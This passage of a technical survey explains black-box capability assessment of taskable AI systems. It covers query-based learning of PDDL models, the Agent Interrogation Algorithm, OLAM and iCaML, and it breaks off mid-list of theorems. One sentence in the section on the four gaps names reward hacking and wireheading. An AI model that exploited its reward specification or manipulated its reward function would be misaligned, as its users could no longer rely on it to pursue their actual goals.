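# Capability assessment of taskable AI in restricted settings, and how far it generalises

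## Why AI systems that take on users' tasks are hard to assess

A taskable AI system accepts goals from its user after deployment and works out for itself how to reach them. Srivastava (2021), in *Unifying Principles and Metrics for Safe and Assistive AI*, defines these systems by this role, so they may use any mechanism for reasoning and planning as long as they carry out high-level, multi-step tasks that a user assigns.

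The usual example is a household robot whose owner may tell it to set the table on Monday and do the laundry on Tuesday. The manufacturer knew neither the house nor the requests when it shipped the robot, and a software update on Monday night may have changed how the robot plans. Before giving an order, the owner needs to know whether the robot, in its present state, can do the task in that house without causing harm. Researchers try to answer that question by testing the system, usually as a black box, which means they can observe its behaviour but cannot inspect its internal workings.

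Srivastava argues that existing machines avoid the problem by restricting either what the machine does or who can use it. A robot vacuum cleaner does so little that almost anyone can use it. An industrial robot can do serious damage, so factories fence it off and let only skilled engineers change its functions. A general household robot has neither restriction. Srivastava therefore thinks it is not enough to require that operators can use a system safely, because the maker of an unsafe system could always reply that the operator lacked training. He proposes that the system must also make it easy for operators to learn to use it safely. To judge a system by that standard, someone independent of the maker has to be able to find out what it can do.

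### What conventional verification needs

Formal verification is a mature way to check a system's safety before release. A tool checks whether any possible run of the system enters a state that the designer has forbidden. Srivastava and Verma (2025), in *User-Driven Capability Assessment of Taskable AI Systems*, say the tool needs the program or controller (with the task built into it), a model of the environment, and the safety property to check. In their example of a car controller, one property forbids any state in which the car is at its final stop with a speed above zero, and another forbids any speed below 0 or above 20.

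The designer supplies all of these inputs. For a taskable system, all of them may be missing.

Srivastava and Fainekos (2024) point out in *Safety Beyond Verification* that the code available at the design stage is a planning or learning algorithm, which produces the actual controller only once a user has set a task. When the designer of a household robot finishes work, for example, the arm movements that will set one family's table do not yet exist. This is true even if the robot does not learn, because a planner whose code never changes still computes new behaviour for each new task and house. Learning makes assessment harder, because the planning code itself then changes from what the designer knew.

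The environment is unknown because the manufacturer has never seen the user's kitchen. The safety property to check depends on the task. Srivastava and Fainekos give the example of a hospital robot. Its designers can verify limits on speed and acceleration, which should hold whatever the robot is doing, but a robot that stays within those limits could still deliver critical medication to the wrong room.

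Srivastava and Fainekos add that the usual product support also fails. A driver who feels odd vibrations while braking can visit a local garage, because cars of one model share a finite set of parts and functions. Robots that have adapted to different homes are no longer alike in this way, so a technician would have to verify a particular robot for a particular task, and the result would not transfer to the next customer's machine.

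Srivastava and Fainekos still consider verification necessary for the physical limits, and engineers may be able to monitor some requirements while the system runs even when they cannot prove them beforehand. Conventional verification establishes whether an implementation meets its designer's specification under stated assumptions about the environment, but the main question in user-driven assessment is whether a particular person can safely use a particular system for the task and place they have in mind.

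### Four gaps between a wish and its outcome

Srivastava and Verma divide the path from a user's wish to its result into steps and find four places where it can go wrong. For the table-setting robot they might look like this:

1. Between intent and specification: the owner is expecting a small child at dinner and wants a plastic cup at one seat, but says only "set the table".
2. Between specification and the AI's objective: the robot translates the request into the formal goal of a plate at each seat, which a table without cutlery would satisfy.
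3. Between objective and behaviour: the planner finds a clumsy plan for that goal, or none, perhaps because of a limit on the arm's reach that the owner does not know about.
4. Between computed behaviour and real outcome: the plan is correct and the plate slips out of the gripper.

Several familiar AI safety problems arise between a user's instruction and the system's behaviour. Srivastava and Verma mention reward hacking, in which an agent exploits flaws in how its reward is specified, and wireheading, in which it manipulates the reward function itself. Srivastava and Fainekos trace misspecified rewards and wireheading to the lack of robust methods for turning a user's inexact instruction into an objective, which is an early step in that process.

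In the tutorial, user-driven assessment covers the whole path from the user's request to the real outcome, and continues for as long as the system is in use. Existing methods are narrower. They start from a formally described state and a formal plan or goal, and record what the agent then brings about. They therefore address the gap between objective and behaviour and, to the extent that the test environment resembles the real one, the gap between computed behaviour and real outcome. They do not check how the agent translates a user's request into a goal, though they can help indirectly with the wording. For example, an owner who reads that a robot can lift a plate only with an empty gripper may phrase a request more carefully.

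### Actions and capabilities

An assessment should describe the results a machine can achieve, because a list of the things it can physically do is a poor guide to them. In the second session of their tutorial, Srivastava and Verma show a game modelled on *The Legend of Zelda*, in which a character called Link has to defeat a monster called Ganon, pick up a key and leave through a door. The agent playing Link has five primitive actions, the keystrokes W, A, S, D and E. A user who knows all five still doesn't know whether the agent can beat the monster. The user wants to know whether it can achieve results such as "defeat Ganon", "go to key" and "open door".

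*Discovering User-Interpretable Capabilities of Black-Box Planning Agents* (Verma, Marpally and Srivastava, 2021) distinguishes an agent's actions from its capabilities. Actions are the choices open to an agent even if it has learned nothing. Capabilities are the high-level behaviours it can produce with its own planning and learning algorithms. Two agents that use the same keystrokes can therefore have different capabilities, and an update to one agent's planner can add or remove capabilities without changing the keystrokes available to it. A specification sheet that lists the agent's actions would be accurate both before and after such an update, but would not show its capabilities at either time.

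A capability description leaves out the keystrokes. The one for "defeat Ganon" is, in effect, that a player in a cell next to a live monster can reach a state in which the monster is dead and its cell is empty.

The use of the term "capability" is not entirely consistent. The earliest method learned descriptions of the individual instructions an agent accepts, and the tutorial also calls these instructions capabilities. The difference between the two senses hardly matters for a delivery robot that accepts the instruction "load truck", but it matters a great deal for the game-playing agent.

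### Reading a capability description

Researchers write these descriptions in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), a standard notation for what must hold before an action and what the action changes. The building blocks are predicates, statements that are true or false in each state of the world. Here is a description of opening a door, adapted from Srivastava and Verma's slides:

```
(:action open-door
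  :parameters (?place)
  :precondition (and (player_at ?place)
                     (door_adjacent ?place)
                     (has_key))
  :effect (door_open))
```

The first line gives the action's name. The word with a question mark is a parameter, a blank that any location can fill, so one description covers every door position in the game. The precondition lists what must be true for the action to succeed: the player is at the place, the door is next to it, and the player has the key. The effect lists what becomes true afterwards. Anything the effect does not mention stays the same, so in this version the player still has the key once the door is open.

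Real outcomes often vary, and a version of the notation with probabilities, PPDDL, allows for that. The effect in the original slide has two branches:

```
  :effect (probabilistic
            0.95 (door_open)
            0.05 (and (game-over) (not (has_key))))
```

A description of possible outcomes might include a 0.95 probability that the door opens and a 0.05 probability that the player loses the key and the game ends. A program can turn such a description into ordinary English almost mechanically, which is a large part of its appeal for assessors who want to report to non-experts.

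Filling in a description by trial and error is hard because there are so many candidates. Srivastava and Verma count the possibilities for this single action with four predicates (they add "the door is open" as a possible precondition) and no probabilities. Each predicate can appear as true, appear as false or be absent in the precondition, and it has the same three options in the effect, which gives 3 × 3 = 9 combinations per predicate and 9⁴ = 6,561 candidate descriptions. This total grows exponentially with the number of actions and predicates, so the assessor has to choose tests that rule out many candidates at a time.

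### How an assessment runs

The idea of placing a separate program between a user and a robot to assess the robot goes back to *Asking the Right Questions* (Verma, Marpally and Srivastava, 2019). In its example, a user is unsure whether a robot can deliver groceries. She could ask a human courier whether it would be all right to carry refrigerated food in a regular bag, and a "yes" in summer would worry her. The program, called an assessment module, puts such questions to the robot for her.

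The module needs a simulator in which the agent can act, a list of the agent's instructions, and a vocabulary of the predicates that the user understands. Each predicate comes with a small function that computes from the simulator's state whether it is true. For toy blocks, the function for "a is on b" might check that the two blocks have the same horizontal coordinates and that a is higher. By that definition, a block hanging in mid-air above b is "on" it. Verma and colleagues acknowledge that vocabularies can be inaccurate in this way. The agent does not need to know the vocabulary.

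The module then sends the agent a query. In *Asking the Right Questions*, a query is a starting state and a plan. Suppose a truck and a package are both at location 1, and the plan is to load the package, drive to location 2 and unload. The agent executes the plan in the simulator, and the response is the number of steps it completed and the final state. If it could load the package but not drive, the response is one step, with the package in the truck at location 1. Another kind of query gives only a starting state and a target state, and the response is whether the agent can get from one to the other.

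The module maintains a set of candidate models of the agent. It looks for a distinguishing query, one to which two candidates predict different answers, and discards any candidate that the agent's response contradicts. It produces a capability model that describes the conditions and effects of each capability in the user's own terms.

Requiring a simulator is a modest demand, since developers of game-playing programs, autonomous cars and factory robots already test in them. Verma and colleagues argue that simulator access also lets a company keep its internal software private while still allowing outside assessment. Verma's 2024 doctoral dissertation, *Data-Efficient Paradigms for Personalized Assessment of Taskable AI Systems*, sets four requirements for an assessment system: interpretability, correctness, applicability to different kinds of AI, and modest demands on manufacturers, who may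 refuse to support anything more complex. The drawback of using a simulator is that the learned model describes how the agent behaves there, so it will not include slipping plates if plates never slip in the simulation.

### The five assumptions of the first method

Srivastava and Verma list five assumptions behind the method in *Asking the Right Questions*:

1. The user's vocabulary matches the simulator's, so the user has words for the differences between states that the simulator represents.
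2. The agent provides a list of its capabilities. The assessor has to learn their conditions and effects but does not have to find out which capabilities exist.
3. The agent is stationary: its behaviour does not change while the assessment is going on or afterwards.
4. Outcomes are deterministic. The same action in the same state always has the same result, which excludes the 5 per cent branch of the door example.
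5. States are fully observable, so the assessor can tell whether each predicate is true at any moment. Nothing relevant sits behind a closed cupboard door.

In *Asking the Right Questions*, Verma and colleagues also assume, though the list omits this, that a simple planning model with preconditions joined only by "and" can express the agent's true behaviour. No single description of that kind fits a robot that can enter a room if it has the key *or* if someone has left the door unlocked.

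If the agent changes, the proposed remedy is to restart the questioning. Later methods identify the capabilities without being given them, allow for chance, or update the old model after a change, but they generally keep several of the other assumptions.

### The research programme from 2021 to 2026

Most of this work comes from Srivastava's laboratory at Arizona State University and its collaborators. *Asking the Right Questions*, first posted in December 2019, and Srivastava's paper on principles both appeared at the 2021 annual conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). Verma and Srivastava (2024) describe four versions of the assessment module in *User-Aligned Autonomous Capability Assessment of Black-Box AI Systems* and call all of them preliminary.

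The AAAI tutorial followed in February 2025. Its announcement, *User-Driven Capability Assessment of Taskable AI Systems* (2025), lists the shortcomings of verification, directions for research, and the solutions available so far, which were "developed for restricted settings". A workshop at the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence in Montreal covered the subject again that August.

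Researchers in AI and in formal methods met from 25 to 30 January 2026 at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science seminars. The seminar's description, Schloss Dagstuhl's *User-Aligned Assessment of AI Systems* (2026), lists 34 participants and calls the assessment of adaptive systems a pressing problem that has had "relatively little research attention". No report of the discussions seems to have appeared yet. The description includes questions that the earlier papers had answered only for simple cases, such as whether well-founded algorithms can identify the limits and capabilities of a system that learns, and how assessment should differ between robots and purely computational agents.

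## Learning a deterministic agent's model by asking it questions

Planning researchers learned models by observing agents long before anyone proposed questioning an agent. Writing a planning model by hand is slow and error-prone, so they built programs that infer it from traces, which record an agent's actions and the states before and after each one. This is easy when the traces include every state and action. To find the preconditions of "unload package", the program collects all the states in which the agent unloaded a package and keeps the facts they share. To find the effects, it compares the states before and after the action and keeps what changed.

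Real traces have gaps, and *Learning action models with minimal observability* (Aineto, Jiménez Celorrio and Onaindia, 2019) compares how much missing information nine systems can tolerate. ARMS, from 2007, needs the actions but not the intermediate states. It turns the traces into weighted logical constraints, and a solver looks for the model that satisfies as much of the total weight as possible. The resulting model may fail to explain some of the observed plans.

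LOCM needs only the names of the actions and objects. It groups objects that appear in the same position in an action's argument list, then builds a finite-state machine for each group. This is a diagram of the conditions an object can be in and the actions that move it from one to another. LOCM derives its own predicates from these diagrams, which is awkward for a user who wants an assessment in her own words.

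Aineto and colleagues' system, FAMA, can work when some or all of the actions are missing from the trace. In one of their examples, the observer sees block B on block A at the start, A on B at the end, and two of the four moves in between. FAMA treats learning as a planning problem. Some steps in the plan write a precondition or an effect into a draft model, and others apply the draft and check it against the trace. If the planner completes such a sequence, it has found a model consistent with everything the observer saw.

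### When every package is brown

A learned model can fit every past observation and still be wrong. Srivastava and Verma give the example of traces in which every package is brown. A learner may conclude that the agent can unload only brown packages, and more traces from the same warehouse will never correct the mistake.

*Learning Causal Models of Autonomous Agents using Interventions* (Verma and Srivastava, 2021) describes a similar error with a driving robot whose starting points all happen to be blue. Some learners try to avoid the error by deleting from the preconditions every fact that no action changes. This doesn't help if the robot can also repaint the locations, and the deletion would also remove a real condition, such as a road between two places.

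Traces can also fail to reveal real conditions. If every observed trip stays inside one city, the learner cannot tell whether the truck can drive to another.

A false condition makes the agent look less capable than it is, while a missing condition makes it look more capable, so a user's plan may fail halfway. Stern and Juba (2017), in *Efficient, Safe, and Probably Approximately Complete Learning of Action Models*, guard against missing conditions by keeping every condition that the traces have not ruled out. They prove that any plan made with the resulting model works in reality, but a planner using the model may find no plan for a problem that has a solution. In the warehouse, the model would never allow the agent to unload a white package.

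*Safe Learning of PDDL Domains with Conditional Effects* (2024) points out that ARMS, LOCM and FAMA offer no such guarantee. Le, Juba and Stern (2024), in *Learning Safe Action Models with Partial Observability*, extended the cautious approach to partially observed states, and their algorithms often did better than FAMA. Caution suits a planner that has only old logs to work from. But an assessor wants to know what the agent can do, so an unnecessary restriction is still an error in the model, and removing it requires trying a white package.

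### Slots and candidates

The assessment module in Verma and colleagues' *Asking the Right Questions* runs tests of this kind using the Agent Interrogation Algorithm, which treats a model as a form with slots to fill.

The tutorial's open-door action has four predicates, each with one slot in the precondition and one in the effect, for a total of eight slots. Each slot can be positive, negative or absent, so there are 3⁸ ways to fill them, which matches the tutorial's count of 9⁴ = 6,561 candidates. Verma and colleagues call a slot a "pal tuple", for predicate, action and location, and a filled slot a "palm tuple", where the m stands for mode.

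*Asking the Right Questions* counts seven options per predicate in a footnote, where the tutorial counts nine. With 2 actions and 5 predicates, this gives 7¹⁰, or about 280 million models. The footnote leaves out predicates that are positive in both the precondition and the effect, or negative in both, because they describe the same behaviour as leaving the predicate out of the effect. For example, if the agent can open the door only when it has the key, adding "the player has the key" to the effect changes nothing. The tutorial counts these duplicates separately. By the footnote's rule, the open-door action has 7⁴ = 2,401 candidates.

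The algorithm starts with an empty form and fills one slot at a time. A partly filled form, called an abstract model, represents every complete model that agrees with it on the filled slots. Filling the first slot of the open-door form in each of the three possible ways gives three abstract models, each representing 3⁷ = 2,187 complete ones. If a test contradicts one of these abstract models, the algorithm discards all 2,187 of its completions, because filling more slots cannot correct a wrong entry.

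Verma and colleagues arrange the abstract models in a lattice. The empty model is at the top, each step down adds one slot, and the complete models are at the bottom. The size of the full lattice can be doubly exponential in the number of predicates and actions, so the algorithm builds only the path it follows.

### One query and one elimination

Suppose the hidden agent can open the door when it is at a place next to the door and has the key. Afterwards the door is open and the agent still has the key. The algorithm begins with the key's slot in the precondition. (It could not begin with an effect, because an assessor who knows nothing about when an action works has no way to test what the action does.) It now has three candidates:

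- Positive: the agent needs the key.
- Negative: the agent must not have the key.
- Absent: the key makes no difference.

To separate "positive" from "negative", the algorithm chooses a starting state in which the player has the key and stands next to the closed door. The plan has one step, opening the door. The positive candidate predicts that the agent will complete the step, and the negative candidate predicts that it will not. The agent opens the door, so its response is one completed step and a final state with the door open. This contradicts the negative candidate, so the algorithm discards that candidate and its 2,187 completions, which leaves 4,374 models.

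The query that separates "positive" from "absent" starts from a state without the key, while the player's position and the plan stay the same. The agent completes no steps, as the "positive" candidate predicts.

The algorithm keeps "absent" for now, because the abstract models do not yet include the other predicates and the agent may have failed for some other reason. A player on the far side of the room, for example, would fail to open the door with or without the key. The algorithm therefore rejects a candidate directly only when the agent completes the whole plan. After a failure, it searches its collection of starting states for one that has all the facts of the failed state plus some others, and in which the action works. It then varies the extra facts one at a time. In this example, the successful state differs from the failed one only in the key, so the agent must need the key. This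 removes "absent" and another 2,187 models, leaving 2,187.

The effects are quicker to determine. A single run that starts with the door closed and ends with it open rules out both "negative" and "absent" for the door's slot in the effect. The algorithm stores the agent's responses, so it can use this run for both comparisons.

No query can fully settle the key's slot in the effect. The run rules out "negative", since the agent still has the key at the end. But "positive" and "absent" predict the same result from every state in which the action works, so the algorithm keeps both. The same is true of the player's position and the door's. This leaves 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 of the 6,561 descriptions, all of which predict the same behaviour, whereas the footnote's rule would leave one.

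### How a planner finds the query

A person can see which states to try for a single door. With 17 actions and 83 predicates, as in one of the experiments, the assessor needs a program to find them. Verma and colleagues turn the search for a query into an ordinary planning problem. They merge the two candidates into an artificial world that contains two copies of every predicate, one copy for each candidate's predictions. The merged world has the following rules:

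1. An action can go ahead if either candidate allows it.
2. If both candidates allow it, each copy of the predicates changes as its own candidate predicts.
3. If only one candidate allows it, a special flag becomes true.

A standard planner searches for a sequence of actions that leads to a state where the flag is true or the two copies differ. If it finds one, that sequence and the starting state form the query. If not, the algorithm tries another starting state. Verma and colleagues prove that the planning problem has a solution exactly when some plan-outcome query distinguishes the two candidates.

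The two candidates differ in one slot of one action, so that action always comes last in the plan. The earlier steps only set up the state for it, and both candidates predict the same outcome for those steps. An additional dummy predicate keeps the planner from using actions whose conditions the abstract models do not yet describe. No plan in the competition experiments was longer than three steps.

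The assessor could use far fewer queries by asking for more informative answers. Verma and Srivastava analyse queries that also require the agent to report which precondition was not satisfied. The assessor then needs about two queries per action, one that fails and one that succeeds. An agent with ten actions would need about 20 queries, compared with the 535 that the original method needed in its hardest test. But an agent can give such an answer only if it knows its own preconditions or tries the action in every possible state. The original method's plan-outcome queries only require the agent to run a short plan, so the method can treat the agent as a black box.

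### The guarantee and its conditions

Verma and colleagues prove that the algorithm always terminates and returns a set of models, each functionally equivalent to the agent's true model. It terminates because each round settles at least one of a finite number of slots. The models are right because the algorithm discards only candidates that the agent's behaviour contradicts. Verma and Srivastava later restated the result in causal terms, saying that the learned model contains all the true causal relationships between facts and actions and no false ones.

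The proof assumes deterministic outcomes, full observability, a stationary agent, and that the agent's true behaviour fits the assumed model form. These conditions matter because the algorithm never reconsiders a model it has discarded. If a gripper slipped once during a test, the algorithm could permanently reject the true model.

The proof also relies on a condition not stated in the theorem. When a plan fails, the algorithm needs a state in which the failed action works, so its collection of starting states must include one. In the experiments, this collection held at most 60 states, which the agent reached by random walks in a simulator.

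If the simulator contains only brown packages and the agent cannot paint them, a random walk will never produce a white one. The assessor avoids the passive learner's mistake only if it can put a white package into the simulator's starting state. Verma and Srivastava acknowledge that an assessor cannot always change one fact without changing others. In a world of toy blocks, for example, taking block B off block A also makes the top of A clear.

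The number of queries grows at most in proportion to the number of actions times the number of instantiated predicates, which are predicates with an action's parameters filled in. For example, the action of loading a truck has three parameters (a package, a truck and a location), so the two-place predicate "at" alone can be instantiated in nine ways. The bound on queries is low compared with the number of possible models, which grows exponentially.

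### Results on planning-competition domains

Verma and colleagues tested the algorithm on ten simulated agents, each running a model from the International Planning Competition, a standard source of planning benchmarks. The algorithm had no access to the models. The table gives averages over ten runs. The number of slots is twice the product of the two columns before it.

| Domain | Instantiated predicates | Actions | Slots | Queries | Time per query |
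|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gripper | 5 | 3 | 30 | 17 | 18.0 ms |
| Blocksworld | 9 | 4 | 72 | 48 | 8.4 ms |
| Miconic | 10 | 4 | 80 | 39 | 9.2 ms |
| Parking | 18 | 4 | 144 | 63 | 16.5 ms |
| Logistics | 18 | 6 | 216 | 68 | 24.4 ms |
| Satellite | 17 | 5 | 170 | 41 | 11.6 ms |
| Termes | 22 | 7 | 308 | 134 | 17.0 ms |
| Rovers | 82 | 9 | 1,476 | 370 | 5.1 ms |
| Barman | 83 | 17 | 2,822 | 357 | 18.5 ms |
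| Freecell | 100 | 10 | 2,000 | 535 | 2.24 s |

The algorithm learned correct models and always used fewer queries than there were slots. Learning took a few seconds or less for each of nine agents. It took about 20 minutes for Freecell, a card game, because each query took more than two seconds. Barman has more slots than Freecell but needed fewer queries and far less time per query, so the number of slots alone does not explain the running time.

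Verma and colleagues compared the interrogation algorithm with FAMA, which they gave random three-action traces. FAMA sometimes came close to the true model sooner, but its accuracy then rose and fell as more traces arrived, so an assessor could not have known when to stop. FAMA ran out of memory on Freecell and Barman, produced a faulty planning problem for Logistics, and could not learn Termes correctly because it assumes preconditions are never negative. In the tutorial's version of the comparison, the interrogation algorithm reached the correct model with 134 queries, while FAMA ran out of memory at 46 traces.

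This comparison is somewhat unfair to FAMA, which was designed for traces with missing states and actions. The two systems also differ in many ways, so the result doesn't show how much of the advantage comes from choosing the tests.

In another experiment, the agents reported states as pictures. Verma and colleagues used two small worlds from the PDDLGym collection of simulated environments, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban and Doors. They wrote an image classifier for each predicate to decide whether the predicate was true. The algorithm found the correct model in both worlds, using an average of 201 queries for Sokoban and 252 for Doors.

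Doors has 10 instantiated predicates and 2 actions, which makes 40 slots, and the algorithm used more than six queries per slot. Verma and colleagues write that they never needed as many queries as there are slots, which is true of the ten competition domains but not of Doors. They do not explain the difference. The Doors result is consistent with the bound, which allows any fixed number of queries per slot, but it suggests that the table's counts may not be a safe guide to other settings.

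The experiment shows that the agent does not have to share the user's vocabulary or use any symbolic vocabulary. It provides little evidence about errors in perception, since Verma and colleagues leave imperfect classifiers to future work.

### Agents that choose their own experiments

The interrogation algorithm is one of several methods that choose what to observe. Yolanda Gil's work on learning by experiment dates from 1994, and the more recent GLIB makes up goals to practise on. *Online Learning of Action Models for PDDL Planning* (Lamanna, Saetti and colleagues, 2021) presents the most similar method, OLAM, in which an agent learns a model of its surroundings while it acts.

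OLAM starts with a model in which every possible fact is a precondition of every action and no action has any effect. If a robot moves from a green room to a blue one, any supposed precondition of the move that was false beforehand can't be necessary, so OLAM removes it and records whatever changed as an effect. If a move fails, at least one of the supposed preconditions that were false must be necessary. OLAM then uses a planner to find a state in which some action would provide new information, and sends the robot there.

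Lamanna and colleagues prove that the exploration ends and that the resulting model is exact from the state where exploration ends, meaning that a plan from that state works in the model if and only if it works in reality. So if a complete search of the model finds no way to reach a goal from that state, the agent cannot reach the goal from there.

Lamanna and colleagues tested OLAM on 23 competition domains and also ran a version that explored at random, which isolates the value of choosing the tests. With chosen tests, on average 92 per cent of the entries in the learned models were correct (precision), and the models contained 99 per cent of the true entries (recall). With random exploration, precision averaged 45 per cent and recall 63 per cent, though these two figures may be swapped, because the paper's text gives OLAM's two averages in the opposite order from its table. The gap is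 large either way, and it is better evidence for active testing than the comparisons with FAMA. OLAM also did at least as well as FAMA in precision and recall on all 13 domains where the two were compared, and it was much faster.

OLAM's remaining errors are almost all of the brown-package kind. It never missed a real precondition, but in 18 of the 23 domains it kept some false ones, and in the worst case about a third of the preconditions it learned were false. These false preconditions were facts that no action could change and that held in every state the agent could reach. The agent can choose its actions but can't change its starting state. An assessor with a simulator may be able to change it, which matters as much for removing false preconditions as choosing good plans does.

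Recent work mostly extends the kinds of model such explorers can learn. In *RAMP*, Benyamin, Mordoch and colleagues (2026) use reinforcement learning to learn models with numerical quantities while the agent acts. *Learning Action Models with Conditional and Quantified Effects via Uncertainty-Guided Exploration* (2026) introduces OHCAM, which learns effects that occur only under certain conditions or that apply to a whole set of objects. The simple form that Verma and colleagues used cannot express either kind of effect.

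### What "correct" means in these tests

Each of the ten competition agents was a program running a hidden PDDL file. Verma and colleagues measured accuracy as the share of that file's entries that the algorithm recovered. This tests the search fairly, because the algorithm wasn't told what the file contained. However, using a hidden file also guarantees that a true model exists, that it fits the assumed form, and that the user's predicates are the right ones. The picture experiment had the same advantage, since the two PDDLGym worlds also run on PDDL files and only their appearance was different.

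A robot controlled by a neural network has no such file, so an assessor has no correct model against which to measure the learned model's error. The robot may also be able to open a door in most positions but fail in a few that the user's predicates do not distinguish from the rest, in which case the theorem no longer applies.

Aineto and colleagues criticise comparing a model with a reference file, even where one exists, because two models can look different and still predict the same behaviour, and because nobody can list every condition that a real action depends on. They propose scoring a model by the number of changes it needs to agree with a set of observed plan executions. An assessor could use this measure on an agent of any design, but a good score would cover only the observed behaviour.

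Even a perfect model of this kind leaves out how well the agent can plan, which the user also wants to know. A plan-outcome query gives the agent a finished plan, so the response does not depend on the agent's ability to find one. Two delivery robots with the same instructions, one with an excellent planner and one with a poor one, would receive the same model. When their owner asks for groceries and leaves the plan to the robot, only one of the two may be able to deliver them.

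## Discovering capabilities that nobody has listed

The interrogation algorithm leaves out how well an agent plans. It also needs a list of the agent's instructions, which is little use for a game-playing agent whose only instructions are keystrokes. *Discovering User-Interpretable Capabilities of Black-Box Planning Agents*, by Verma and colleagues, addresses both problems. Its algorithm, iCaML (interactive Capability Model Learning), records the agent solving tasks and extracts a list of candidate capabilities from the recordings. It then completes the description of each capability by asking the agent to get from one state to another by any means it has.

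iCaML drops two of the five assumptions behind the first method. The agent doesn't have to provide a list of capabilities, and the user's vocabulary can be coarser than the simulator's. The other three remain: the agent must be stationary, its outcomes deterministic and its states fully observable.

### From raw states to candidate capabilities

In the Zelda-like game, the agent works with the colours of individual pixels. The user's vocabulary has seven predicates for where objects are, which cells are walls, which are empty, what Link is next to, whether he has the key, whether Ganon is alive and whether Link has escaped. An abstraction function translates each raw state into the list of predicates that are true in it.

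Many raw states give the same list. In *Learning User-Interpretable Descriptions of Black-Box AI System Capabilities*, an extended version of the paper, Verma, Marpally and Srivastava (2021) point out that no predicate records which way Link is facing, although he has to face Ganon to defeat him. Four raw states that differ only in Link's direction therefore look identical to the user.

iCaML first gives the agent random tasks, each with a starting state and a goal state, and records every state the agent passes through. The table shows part of one such recording, with cells and facts based on Srivastava and Verma's slides and keystrokes added for illustration. Link starts in cell 6-3, facing up, and Ganon is in cell 5-3 to his left.

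| Keystroke | What happens in the game | What changes in the user's vocabulary |
|---|---|---|
| A | Link turns left to face Ganon | Nothing |
| E | Link defeats Ganon, who disappears | Ganon is no longer alive, in cell 5-3 or next to Link; cell 5-3 is empty |
| A | Link moves left | Link is in cell 5-3 and no longer in 6-3; cell 6-3 is empty and 5-3 is not |

The first keystroke changes the raw state but not the abstract one, so iCaML removes the repeated abstract state. This leaves three abstract states with two changes between them, and each change becomes a candidate capability. iCaML finds the candidate for defeating a monster because some of the user's predicates changed, with no input specifying that an agent might do this.

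The differences between the two states give a first draft of the effects. For the second row of the table, the draft effects are that cell 5-3 becomes empty and Ganon is no longer alive, in that cell, or next to Link. The state before the change also rules out some preconditions. Ganon was alive and Link did not have the key, so the capability cannot require Ganon to be dead or Link to have the key.

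So far, the draft applies only to Ganon and these two cells. To generalise it, iCaML puts the facts in a fixed order and numbers the objects as they appear. With the facts "Ganon is alive", "Link is in 6-3", "Ganon is in 5-3" and "Link is next to Ganon", Ganon becomes object 1, Link object 2, cell 6-3 object 3 and cell 5-3 object 4. If Link defeats Ganon in another corner of the map, numbering the objects this way produces the same pattern, and iCaML merges the two candidates.

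A complete list of capabilities could include many that a user doesn't care about, so the software also accepts a list of the properties that interest the user, such as having the key or having escaped.

### Asking the agent to get from one state to another

The draft is still incomplete. The recording includes facts that may have had nothing to do with Link's success, such as the position of the door. It can also miss an effect that was already true beforehand, because nothing visibly changes.

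iCaML fills the gaps slot by slot with the interrogation algorithm's plan-outcome queries. The plan in such a query is now a sequence of capabilities, such as "go next to door" and then "open door", and the agent has no such instructions. iCaML cannot translate the capabilities into keystrokes either, because the right keystrokes depend on where Link starts.

It therefore turns the plan into a series of waypoints, the abstract states that the plan should pass through, and builds a matching raw state in the simulator for each one. It then asks the agent whether it can get from the first raw state to the second, from the second to the third, and so on. For each of these state-reachability queries, the agent tries to reach the next state using its own planner or policy, and the answer is yes or no.

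Suppose the query asks what happens if Link goes to the door and opens it without the key. The agent can get from the starting state to a state next to the door, but it can't get from there to a state with the door open. iCaML converts these answers back into the result of the original query, which is that the agent completed one step of the plan and ended up next to the door.

For "defeat Ganon", one of the slots asks whether the monster must be alive beforehand. The first waypoint has Ganon alive next to Link, and the second is the same state without Ganon. The agent gets from one to the other. A description that required the monster to be dead would make this impossible, so iCaML discards it. After similar tests for the other slots, the finished description, with the blanks renamed for readability, is:

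```
(:capability c4
  :parameters (?player ?here ?monster ?there)
  :precondition (and (alive ?monster)
                     (at ?player ?here)
                     (at ?monster ?there)
                     (next_to ?monster))
  :effect (and (clear ?there)
               (not (alive ?monster))
               (not (at ?monster ?there))
               (not (next_to ?monster))))
```

The algorithm calls this capability "c4". A person has to read the description and recognise it as "defeat Ganon".

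Building a raw state from an abstract one requires an extra program, which Srivastava and Verma list among the inputs as a "sampler". It takes a state in the user's vocabulary and returns a complete simulator state that matches it, so it has to choose values for everything the vocabulary leaves out, such as the direction Link is facing.

State-reachability queries test the agent's own planning, but only over short distances, because neighbouring waypoints are one capability apart. Two delivery robots with unequal planners would receive different models if the weaker planner could not get a package into the truck at all. The models could still be the same if the weaker planner could manage each step and failed only at combining them.

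### Local connectivity

Verma and colleagues prove several properties of iCaML, assuming a condition called local connectivity. It requires that if two raw states have the same description in the user's vocabulary, some sequence of primitive actions leads from one to the other. Formally, let *f* be the abstraction function and let *f*⁻¹(*s̃*) be the set of raw states it maps to the abstract state *s̃*. Then for every *s̃* and every pair *sᵢ*, *sⱼ* in *f*⁻¹(*s̃*), there must be actions *a*₁, …, *a*ₙ that take the simulator from *sᵢ* to *sⱼ*.

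Link's direction satisfies this condition. If he is facing left and the agent presses the key for "up", he turns without leaving his cell. The agent can therefore turn him from any of the four directions to any other, and it doesn't matter that the user has no word for them. A description that says Link can defeat an adjacent monster is true whichever way he is facing at the start, because the agent can turn him first.

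Suppose the rules were different and Link needed an arrow to defeat Ganon, but had only one and could never replace it. If the vocabulary had no predicate for arrows, the state in which Link still had the arrow and the state in which he had used it would look the same. The agent could get from the first to the second by wasting the shot, but could never get back. Local connectivity would therefore fail, and the description of "defeat Ganon" would be true in one of the two states and false in the other.

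The condition is hard to meet in robotics, where batteries run down, food gets cooked and glasses break. Even reversible details can cause trouble, because "the pot is on the plate" covers many exact positions, some of which may block the robot's next step. Srivastava and Verma describe a 2022 method by Tom Silver and colleagues in which robots learn skills from demonstrations. Each skill includes a sampler that can propose several raw states for the same abstract result, so the robot isn't limited to a single position for the pot. The method builds a robot's skills rather than assessing a finished black box, but it deals with the same loss of detail.

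### Four theorems and their conditions

Besides local connectivity, the proofs assume that a deterministic model written in the user's predicates can express what the agent does. Under these conditions, Verma and colleagues prove four results for a stationary, fully observable agent:

1. The model is consistent with the recordings. For every abstract change that the agent made, the model contains a capability that explains it.
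2. The model is maximally consistent. Adding any further precondition or effect would contradict something that could be done by at least one agent capable of producing the same recordings.
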